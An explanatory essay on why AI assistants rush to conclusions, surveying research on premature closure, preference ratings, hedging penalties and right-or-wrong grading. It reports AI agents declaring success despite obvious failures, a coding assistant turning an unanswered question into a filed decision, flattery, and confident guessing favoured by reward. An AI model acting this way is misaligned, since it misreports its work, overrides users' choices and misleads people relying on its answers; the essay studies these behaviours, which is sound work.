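# Why AI assistants push toward conclusions in open-ended conversation

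## What pushing toward a conclusion looks like, and how assistants are trained

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained to reply to people in conversation. Most requests have an answer, and the assistant should give it right away. Other conversations have no answer yet, because the user is still exploring a problem and working out what the question is. Assistants often push toward a conclusion in those conversations too, by offering a complete solution, announcing success, or suggesting that it is time to stop. Researchers have proposed several causes and disagree about which matters most.

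In a hypothetical conversation, a graduate student tells an assistant late one evening that she has noticed frogs in noisy ponds calling at a higher pitch. She wonders whether the noise is the reason or whether noisy ponds simply hold younger, smaller frogs. She isn't sure this could become a study and would like to think it through. The assistant calls her idea a major insight and lays out a five-stage study with sample sizes. It says the matter of age is settled because she can restrict the sample to adults, which is wrong because adult frogs also differ in age and size. It then lists next steps, beginning with a grant application, and says this is a good place to stop for the night.

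### Four behaviours

The assistant answered too early when it gave the student a plan. Her message was an underspecified request, one that leaves out information needed to answer it well, such as how many ponds she can reach and what result would interest her. The assistant responded with an answer attempt, a reply that offers a complete solution rather than a question, a discussion or a partial step. In *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) call this premature execution. They describe it in essay writing, where someone with a vague idea requests a draft and receives a polished text whose structure and tone they never chose.

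Calling the idea a major insight is different because it judges the work. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, found a stronger form of this judgement when they had a chain of six language-model agents attempt four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and the recurring faults included "overexcitement that declares success despite obvious failures". Missing information cannot explain this fault, because the failures were in plain view.

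An assistant can also suggest ending a session before anyone has reached a conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported Claude's habit of telling users to get some rest, which it once did at half past eight in the morning. *Agon* (2026) describes similar behaviour in an automated research system, where agents dropped an idea after a single negative experiment and one run halted to wait for a human decision that wasn't needed. *Agon* attributes this to a lack of "intrinsic drive", which is more a description of the behaviour than an explanation.

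The remark about age closes a side question by labeling it. A programmer writing for O'Reilly gives a clear example of this from Claude Code, a programming assistant. A code review had raised two concerns. The model proposed deferring both to a later release unless the programmer wanted them fixed immediately, but in the same reply it filed them as "deferred to v1.5.8". The programmer wrote, "A question I hadn't answered had become a decision." A separate Claude Code agent with a fresh memory behaved the same way, which makes it less likely that a long, crowded conversation was the cause.

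These behaviours may not all have the same cause. Early answering happens in the first reply, far from any length limit, whereas advice to stop for the night could well depend on how long the conversation has run. Training would reward declaring success whenever the grader relies on the agent's own account of its work. Human software projects often defer things to the next version, so a model could have picked up that phrasing from them. These explanations are guesses, but they point to different stages of training, and evidence about one behaviour does not necessarily apply to the others.

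### Premature closure and its neighbours

"Premature closure", the usual name for committing to a conclusion too soon, comes from the study of medical error. Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, asked physicians, residents and students to write complete problem lists from three case abstracts, and found that premature closure was frequent. Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986), in *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, audited real records and judged the diagnosis unjustified in 24 of 35 cases. Doctors at every level of training made the error, and their colleagues accepted their conclusions without question.

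*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) analyzed one hundred diagnostic errors and found that the most common cause was premature closure, which it defines as failing to go on considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Inadequate knowledge was an uncommon cause. A more recent experiment, *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, suggests one way premature closure can happen. When a striking but misleading finding came at the start of a case, students spent less time on each word of the case and made more mistakes. When the same kind of finding came at the end, they did not speed up.

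Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) extended the term to language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They define it as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", meaning that a model gives an answer, a recommendation or clinical guidance when another response would have been safer. The safer response might be to ask a clarifying question, to abstain because the model does not know or lacks enough information, to refuse, or to refer the person to urgent care. All five leading models they tested showed premature closure, at rates that varied widely with the type of question.

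That definition depends on what counts as "inappropriate". Handler and colleagues could determine this because physicians had already labeled the test questions by whether they held enough context, and a direct answer to any of the 250 that did never counted as premature. Nobody can label the frog conversation that way, because part of the missing information is what the student wants, and she does not know yet. Outside medicine, premature closure therefore needs a broader definition: committing to an answer, plan or conclusion before the available information supports it, where the user's own aims count as information.

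Pushing toward a conclusion is different from sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with their stated beliefs at the expense of truth. In the frog example, only the compliment is sycophantic. A purely sycophantic assistant would drop the plan as soon as the student said she did not want one. But when the O'Reilly programmer objected repeatedly, the model agreed that it had fallen back into its old pattern, then did so again.

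Verbosity is also different from pushing toward a conclusion, since a one-word "yes" can close a question too early and a very long reply can leave it open. Lambert's (2025) textbook on how developers train assistants, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats sycophancy and verbosity as separate biases in the training data. Jo and colleagues cite both as evidence that assistants are biased toward immediate compliance. That inference seems hasty, because either bias could occur without the other and without any rush to finish.

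Sometimes a quick answer is appropriate. If a complete passenger list does not contain a name, the person is not on board, and an assistant that asks for more information has made a mistake. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests this kind of reasoning and labels such requests "excessive ask". Some users also complain of the opposite problem, in which replies hold back part of the answer and end on a teaser to keep the chat going. *ChatGPT's Newer Models Have a Cliffhanger Problem* describes this pattern, but its evidence is only anecdotal.

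### From text predictor to assistant

Every assistant starts as a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Post-training is everything developers then do to turn it into an assistant. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) summarizes the stages: supervised fine-tuning teaches form; preference tuning teaches taste, using a learned judge for scoring; and the newest stage uses a program for scoring. Any of these stages could introduce a push toward conclusions.

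A base model continues text rather than answering it. Given a question about the capital of France, Lambert notes, it might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until it runs out of room or produces a special token that marks the end of the text. Where it stops therefore depends on where human documents stop. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that prompts ending with the mark that closes a block of code often produced an empty reply, probably because the text already looked finished. But base models have not yet learned a habit of solving problems. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B, a small base model, returned only another question when prompted for a creative solution to a student's problem.

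In the next stage, **supervised fine-tuning**, developers collect example conversations and train the model to predict the assistant's side of them. In an exercise that Lambert provides, a small base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers and stops. So the model also learns to stop partly from the examples. The assistant asks few questions in these examples. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) examined two common post-training datasets and found that the assistant asked at least one question in 11.83% of the samples in one and 18.35% in the other.

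Whether fine-tuning creates the habit is less clear. *Grounding Gaps* found no link between the number of fine-tuning steps and how closely a model matched people in checking for shared understanding. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that extra fine-tuning had a large effect. Beforehand, its LLaMA and Qwen models answered ambiguous turns directly and almost never chose the right action. Afterwards, they chose it 68% and 71% of the time, and lost only one or two points on clear turns. The results are compatible if the content of the examples matters but the amount of training does not. Assistants may also pick up the habit from other assistants. The roughly one million examples used to train Tülu 3, an openly documented model, came largely from existing models such as GPT-4o, and Tülu 3 could have learned any haste in those models' replies.

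**Preference data and the reward model.** Preference data record which of two or more replies a rater judged better. From these records developers train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,\,y_c)\, -\, r(x,\,y_r)\right)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the reply the rater chose, $y_r$ the reply the rater rejected, and $r$ the score. Suppose the reward model gives the five-stage frog plan a score of 2 and a clarifying question a score of 1. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will prefer the plan about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

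In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. But training still favors high scores rather than matching the split among raters, so the assistant can come to follow a preference almost always, even if 27 in 100 raters did not share it.

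*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. According to Lambert, developers normally collect a preference only on the last prompt of a conversation. In this single-turn rating, the rater judges one reply without seeing how the conversation continues. A clarifying question therefore looks like a delay, because its benefit comes later. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) instead has simulated users reply to the question, then judges it by the answer it led to. Even this method favors the direct answer in a tie, to discourage needless questions.

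**Reinforcement learning on checked answers.** For mathematics and code, developers can have a program check the answers instead of human raters. The method got its current name with Tülu 3 in late 2024, and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 made it famous. R1 used about 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for its base model. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning's share has grown since. The simplest scheme is binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A clarifying question then earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might earn a point. If developers also subtract points for length or cost, a model can score higher just by stopping early.

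The training stages overlap. R1's last round combined checked answers with reward models, and several newer recipes train a set of specialist models and then distil them, which means training a single model to imitate them all. A finished assistant carries the effects of every stage, and the companies behind the leading models have not published the full details of their training. We therefore can't tell where an assistant's habit of rushing to a plan came from just by watching it.

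There are four competing explanations, and more than one may be true. The first is that raters who judge a single reply favour one that looks complete and confident, and RLHF trains models to write replies like that. The second is that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for asking a question or admitting ignorance, so models learn to commit to an answer every time. The third is that models copy their endings from human text, or have learned to wrap up because of length penalties and the limits of the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The fourth is that most people do want a quick answer, and assistants give one to everyone, including users who wanted to keep thinking.

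## The view that human preference ratings teach it

Companies ask people to rate replies because nobody can write down a formula for a good one. If the ratings make assistants rush to conclusions, raters must have favored replies that reach one, whether or not they meant to. The best argument that raters favored such replies starts from the fact that they usually see little of the conversation.

### What one reply shows a rater

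Zhang, Knox and Choi make this argument in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. When they gave GPT-4 and Google's Gemini a question in which "football" could mean either of two sports, each model assumed one and answered. They speculate that raters who judge only a single turn can't see what a clarifying question would have gained, and so may come to favor answers that are "complete but presumptuous". They did not test this on human raters.

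Written guidelines can push raters the same way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human ratings, instructed raters to penalize answers that are too short and miss important information. The rule is presumably aimed at lazy answers, but a clarifying question is also short and lacks the information the user asked for, so a rater who applied the rule literally would mark it down.

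Suppose 100 people ask an assistant how long a football game lasts. Sixty mean association football and want to hear "90 minutes", while the other 40 mean American football and want to hear "60 minutes". The assistant can either answer "90 minutes" or ask which sport they mean.

| What the rater sees | The 60 who mean association football | The 40 who mean American football | People with the right answer |
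|---|---|---|---|
| "90 minutes" | Right answer at once | Wrong answer | 60 |
| The clarifying question alone | No answer yet | No answer yet | 0 |
| The clarifying question and the rest of the exchange | Right answer one turn later | Right answer one turn later | 100 |

Suppose the same 100 people act as single-turn raters, choosing between "90 minutes" and the bare question. The 60 pick "90 minutes" because it is exactly what they wanted and the question tells them nothing. The 40 should pick the question, although some may dislike both replies. The direct answer therefore wins by at least 60 to 40. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60-40 split corresponds to a score gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. RLHF trains the assistant toward higher-scoring replies, so it can end up answering directly nearly every time.

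Raters who see the whole exchange can tell that the clarifying question got everyone the right answer, while the direct answer worked for only 60. If these raters voted, the direct answer might well win 60 to 40 again, because the 60 would have received their answer either way, and sooner without the question. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by averaging correctness over all users instead of counting votes. Clarifying questions are therefore at a disadvantage both because raters don't see later turns and because majority voting favors the more common reading, while the benefit of asking goes mostly to people with the less common one.

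Zhang and colleagues judge a question by the answer it leads to, a method they call double-turn rating. To simulate users, they took real Google searches for which several annotators had recorded different correct answers, treated each answer as one user's intention, and trained a model to reply as that user would. For comparison, they ranked the same candidate questions with Starling, a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences.

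The researchers measured success with an F1 score, which compares a system's answers with the answers its users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on double-turn preferences raised the score by 5 to 7 points in all three models they tried. Training on Starling's rankings raised it by 2.4 points in one model and changed it by less than a point in the other two.

This result supports the argument only indirectly, because every system in the comparison always asked a question, so Starling only ranked questions against each other. It shows that single-turn preferences are poor at picking out useful questions, but not whether they favor answers over questions. In a second, more relevant experiment, a Llama 2 model could either ask or answer. It asked 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 56% after double-turn preference training, so preferences can evidently teach a model to ask. But Zhang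 and colleagues did not train the same model on single-turn preferences, which they would have needed to do to show that ordinary ratings teach a model not to ask.

Their simulated users also knew exactly what they wanted, unlike the graduate student with the frogs. If the assistant had asked what result would interest her, she might have had no answer, and a rater looking one turn ahead would have seen little benefit in the question. The question might have helped her only after several turns, or when she designed a study a week later.

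### Hedged answers score lower

Raters might also teach assistants to sound sure. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" tell the user that a matter is still partly open. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how an open reward model scored hedges. They paired questions about capital cities with only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average. Openings that stressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", averaged 0.82, and hedged openings averaged −1.86.

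Zhou and colleagues then looked at the preference data behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. They conclude that raters were biased against uncertainty rather than drawn to certainty.

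That distinction matters less to readers. In another of their experiments, participants saw only the opening of a reply and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. People seem to take a plain statement as a confident one, so training that removes hedges makes an assistant sound surer even if it never learns to say "I'm certain".

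The reward model's scores also favored plain openings over hedged ones far more strongly than raters' choices did. The gap in scores was 5.89, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a prediction that raters would choose the plain opening 99.7% of the time. Raters actually preferred it only slightly. The exact figure deserves little weight, because an opening with no answer attached is an odd thing to score. Still, the reward model may have turned raters' mild dislike of hedging into a severe penalty.

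Zhou and colleagues also compared models from before and after RLHF. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, the base models produced more hedges than emphatic statements, and the RLHF models did the reverse. All of these models are now several generations old.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) updated the test in *One Bias After Another*, examining the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four newer ones, including the leader on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. They took multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and worded each answer in two ways, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". By their standard, a reward model that can do the task should score a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain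 wrong answer.

The reward models did not follow that order. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. It fell by 9.4 points for the old reward model and by between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer ones. This does not prove that the bias has grown, because the old model was close to guessing on these questions and had little accuracy to lose.

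Comparing two wrong answers avoids that problem, since the hedged one should score higher regardless of the reward model's knowledge. On school mathematics, the old reward model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 26.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% to 5.6% for the newer ones. The newer models also favored hedged wrong answers less often on the other three benchmarks, with one exception. On this measure, reward models penalize hedging more than they did in 2023.

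It is also easy to remove. A reward model represents each reply as a long list of numbers, $h$, and computes the score from that list. Fein and colleagues took the average list for hedged replies, subtracted the average list for plain ones, and scaled the difference to length one. The resulting direction, $p$, tracks hedging. They then subtracted from every reply the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

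$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

After this correction, a hedge changed the accuracy of the four newer models by less than two points, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one more often than not on questions they got right, but mostly scored the hedged version higher on questions they got wrong. The penalty therefore looks like a shallow reaction to certain phrases, and this reaction had hidden some real information about which answers were doubtful. Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether such an assistant would express doubt more often.

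Developers can also design preference data to reward doubt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a way to generate preference data, includes instructions to judge honesty by whether a reply's confidence matches its correctness, and to favor replies that state precisely what is uncertain. The bias against hedges therefore comes from particular instructions and raters, and a developer could choose others.

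The evidence on hedges helps explain why assistants sound sure, but it does much less to explain why they answer instead of asking. An assistant could hedge every line of the five-stage frog study and still have given the student a plan she never asked for.

### Fewer questions, or questions at other moments

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh and colleagues studied three ways people check that they understand each other: clarifying questions, follow-up questions that seek more detail, and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took transcripts of emotional support conversations between people, stopped each one just before the supporter spoke, and had a model write the next turn so they could compare it with the human supporter's.

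To isolate the effect of preference training, the researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. They tested ten versions saved during training. The longer the training had run, the less closely the model matched human supporters in when it used each of the three acts. The correlation between training steps and agreement with the supporters was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

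The training data may explain this, since questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. But a language model had judged these replies, so the figures cannot show what human raters prefer. Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama models that other researchers had trained on human ratings. DPO reduced those models' agreement with human supporters by an average of 42.5%, and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 39.0%. The frequency of the acts themselves fell by only 12.1% and 7.0%, respectively.

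Even that small drop was not uniform. The final Mistral model asked follow-up questions in fewer turns than the version that had only been fine-tuned (16.0% against 20.0%), but it gave more acknowledgements (19.1% against 12.1%). Clarifying questions went from 0.5% of turns to 0.9%, a change well within the margin of error. Even the human supporters asked them in only about 3% of turns, so there was little room for a drop. Shaikh and colleagues describe the overall effect as a reduction in these acts, but their results are clearer evidence that preference training made the models use them at the wrong moments, when a question may help someone seeking support no more than silence would.

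### Ratings without settled preferences

The argument so far assumes that raters have preferences to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that raters always do. They draw on sixty years of survey research in which people readily answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

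Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human ratings. In one of them, PRISM, one rater scored the same exchange three times. The user wrote "Hello", the assistant offered to help, and the scores out of 100 were 10, 50 and 100. They collected 44 cases in which a rater had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real opinion and 14 reflected an opinion the rater had formed on the spot.

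One of those 14 bears directly on premature closure. A user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the assistant gave a neutral reply. The same rater scored that reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it could look either balanced or evasive, depending on which reading came to mind. A reply that leaves a question open probably risks looking evasive more often than one that settles it.

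Inconsistent ratings can teach an assistant to push toward conclusions only if the raters' errors favor complete answers. If raters chose at random, the complete answer and the clarifying question would each win half the time, and the reward model would learn to score them equally. There is some reason to expect a bias toward complete answers, because a rater with no settled view has to judge by what is on the screen, and a finished plan gives them more to judge than a question does. Ghafouri and colleagues found a bias in judgments of harm, where the less consistent raters were about 13 points more lenient on a 100-point scale, but they did not look for one toward complete answers.

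They also concede that raters often have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than the other, and that nobody has yet shown how much unstable ratings affect the finished model. Their evidence comes from scores on a scale, whereas RLHF usually relies on choices between two replies, which raters may make more consistently. Their work is stronger evidence against a different inference, that assistants hurry because people have shown they want them to. Assistants could learn the habit from ratings even if no rater wanted them to hurry.

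### The same model before and after

The most direct test of this view is to compare one model before and after preference training. The leading companies do not publish the versions needed for this, but some open projects release their model after every training stage.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) used such copies to study how far models go along with a user's opinion. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, the measured effect of a stated opinion rose from +19 to +42 during preference training. This is a change in sycophancy rather than premature closure, but it shows how strongly preference training can affect a model's behavior in conversation. Recent models from the leading companies resist being swayed by a "right?" at the end of a question, while no version of the open models did so at any stage. The companies may use a training step that the open projects lack. If so, open models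 are an uncertain guide to what preference training does to ChatGPT or Claude.

Not all open models change in the expected direction. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that the smaller OLMo 3 7B refused to answer more often after preference training, and also made more claims that held up when checked. Preference training seems to have helped here, since refusing to answer is one of the safer responses that premature closure displaces.

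In the largest of these comparisons, *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked several models 22,267 trivia questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose words the model had given an average probability of at least 95%. Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each training stage, shows the pattern most clearly. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's percentages.

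| Version of Tülu 3 | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| After preference training | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checked answers | 852 | 13% |

Confident errors rose more than thirteenfold. Much of this rise happened because the model became more confident in general, including when it was right. The last column adjusts for that and shows a smaller but still substantial rise, from 4% to 13%.

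Huang and colleagues explain the effect of DPO with its mathematics. Let $\Delta$ stand for how much more the training has raised the (log) probability of the preferred reply than that of the rejected one. The loss $L$, the quantity that training tries to reduce, changes with $\Delta$ as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) < 0$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$, the S-shaped function in the Bradley-Terry formula, is always between 0 and 1. The expression is therefore always negative, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Training keeps widening the gap between the two replies even when the model has no information about the subject and no basis for choosing between them.

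The push weakens as the gap widens, though, so its practical effect depends on how long training lasts. In one experiment, a Mistral model that had already been through post-training began with 1,615 confident errors. It made 1,630 after one pass through the preference data and 2,409 after eight. When Huang and colleagues capped the gap, the total after eight passes was only 1,559, which supports their explanation. One model, Qwen3-8B, showed no runaway growth in confidence under DPO.

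The exact multiples may be unreliable, because the paper's figures for what appears to be the same Mistral base model vary between 63 and 186 confident errors across tables. The test also required the models to reply with only a name, so they couldn't hedge or ask a question. It therefore measured how firmly a model settles on an answer when it has to give one, not whether it chooses to answer too soon.

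Within those limits, preference training accounts for much of the increase in confident errors in the Tülu 3 results, but not all of it. That stage added 363 of the 789 extra errors, more than any other. But supervised fine-tuning had already quadrupled the number of confident errors before any preference data was used, and the last stage, in which a program rather than a rater checked the answers, added another 231.

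## The view that right-or-wrong grading teaches it

Tülu 3's confident errors kept rising during the last stage of its training, even though human raters took no part in that stage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known argument that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing. The paper is about hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, but its argument applies to any reply that commits to an answer too soon.

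### Why a guess beats an abstention

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Under binary grading, a blind guess at a birthday scores about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

Their formal result extends this to any question with a finite number of possible replies, provided that at least one reply earns the point and no abstention does. Since some reply is certain to be right, at least one must have a better than zero chance, even if the test-taker has little idea which. Giving that reply earns more on average than abstaining, which always earns zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. The proof is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say, but the result matters because so many tests meet its assumptions.

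A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. Under binary grading its guess is worth 0.2 points. Now let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold that the test's designers choose. If $p$ is the probability of being right, answering is worth on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. A model that is 80% sure still gains by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2). Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its threshold, as some human exams do, so that the test-taker can tell whether a guess is worth the risk.

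They also surveyed ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave minimal credit. WildBench uses a language model to score replies to real users' requests out of 10. A reply that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may well score below a partly false answer. WildBench also can't reward a well-chosen question, because it scores only the final response, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out.

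### What an accuracy score leaves out

A revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The table's last column is calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs 3 |
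|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −209.8 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right (21.8% against 20.2%). It had scored lower before because it declined to answer more often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

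The same paper tests a simple way to reduce errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models at the start of 2026. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer lost a point. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected an improvement.

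The researchers then stated the scoring in each question. The models abstained more as the penalty grew, but not nearly enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no consistency check, all four would have scored higher by never answering. A test-taker who knew their own limits and cared only about points would have done better. Either the models overrate what they know, or they answer out of habit even when the instructions penalize wrong answers.

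### From test scores to training

A benchmark score is not necessarily a training signal. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes the reward a model receives in training from the scores developers use to choose between versions, and both from product decisions. The argument from benchmarks is mostly about choosing between versions, where developers have some freedom. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on SimpleQA.

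Reinforcement learning on checked answers, however, often uses a binary reward too. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes this as the standard design for short factual questions.

If a model tries one question ten times, it might give two right answers, five wrong ones and three replies of "I don't know". Right answers earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.2. Common training methods compare each attempt with that average. The right answers are 0.8 above it, so training makes them more likely. The wrong answers and the "I don't know" replies are all 0.2 below it, so training makes both less likely and doesn't distinguish between them. If none of the ten attempts had been right, they would all have matched the average and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The model therefore learns the habit of answering from questions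 it sometimes gets right, and the habit does harm when it spreads to questions the model cannot answer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that the habit of answering spreads to questions that have no answer. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on unanswerable questions, such as problems that lacked a key number. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" when they did not know. Training cut the rate of such replies by more than 80% in some cases, and one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ended at 1% or less on all three test sets. Adding some unanswerable problems to the training, and rewarding the models for admitting they did not know, largely reversed the effect in three of the four models. The problem therefore seems to come from what is rewarded rather than from reinforcement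 learning itself.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested saved versions of Tülu 3 on a wider range of questions, using 20 datasets of questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer. In most categories, supervised fine-tuning and preference training made the model better at abstaining, and reinforcement learning on checked answers then made it worse. But in the category where the context lacked details needed for an answer, which is the closest to an underspecified request, abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples contained few such questions. This drop came before reinforcement learning, so right-or-wrong grading cannot have started that part of the habit.

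They also report that two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. This is weak evidence about rewards, because the developers of both models trained them to imitate other models' written reasoning and did no reinforcement learning of their own. The two models may have learned to abstain less from models that did go through reinforcement learning, but the comparison can't show that.

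The habit can also appear in tasks very different from the training task. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call software tools that were not available, even though the training involved no tools. The same problem appeared when the researchers merely prompted a model to reason, so the reward is probably not the only cause.

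### From one answer to a conversation

Kalai and colleagues note that binary grading gives no credit for asking for clarification. But their mathematical analysis covers only one question and one reply. They acknowledge that it leaves out ambiguity, such as when someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. Applying their argument to conversation therefore requires further steps.

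Most reinforcement learning for language models covers a single turn, according to *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025). In single-turn training, a clarifying question can't lead to a rewarded answer because nobody replies to it. If the checker expects a single answer, a response that gives two interpretations and lets the user choose also earns no reward. Neither does a promising but unfinished line of thought.

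A model trained with right-or-wrong grading can still learn to weigh alternatives, because doing so can lead to the right answer, which earns the reward. Reasoning models often consider several possibilities before they reply. But the grading doesn't reward them for leaving any of those possibilities open at the end, which is what a user who is still exploring would need.

The most direct evidence that models take this habit into conversation comes from *ICPO* (2026), which used simulated conversations about mathematics to examine models before and after standard training on checked answers. When a request was underspecified or ambiguous, the trained models tended to give an overconfident answer instead of asking for what was missing. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, likewise warn that this kind of training can encourage models to invent missing information.

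In those experiments, each problem had a definite answer and the researchers had held back part of the question, but the graduate student with the frogs had no hidden answer for the assistant to find. A model with a habit of completing mathematics problems may plausibly hand her a five-stage study, but this is an inference. The theory explains some of the other behaviors less well. A program that grades a model's code by running it ignores whatever the model says about the code, so neither a false claim of success nor a suggestion to stop for the night improves the grade.

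### Grading the whole conversation

Right-or-wrong grading can also favor questions, if the grader waits for the end of the conversation. In the football example, 60 of 100 users meant association football, so answering "90 minutes" at once earns 0.6 points on average. Asking first and then answering earns 1 point, minus whatever the question costs. As long as that cost is below 0.4, a model that maximizes its score will ask. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) gives a reward of this kind:

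$$R = F_1 - \lambda L$$

Here $F_1$ measures how well the final answer covers what the user needed, $L$ is the length of the conversation, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each extra turn. The problem with ordinary training on checked answers is therefore less that the grade is binary than that it comes after a single reply, a flaw shared by single-turn rating.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) includes 38 simulated consultations in which the user reveals important facts only gradually, and the agent has to draw them out before answering. Across 13 models, the number of rounds explained less than 1% of the variation in success, while the quality of the questions explained 76%. Some of that link may exist because stronger models are better overall, including at asking questions. Still, a model could not do well on these tasks by answering immediately.

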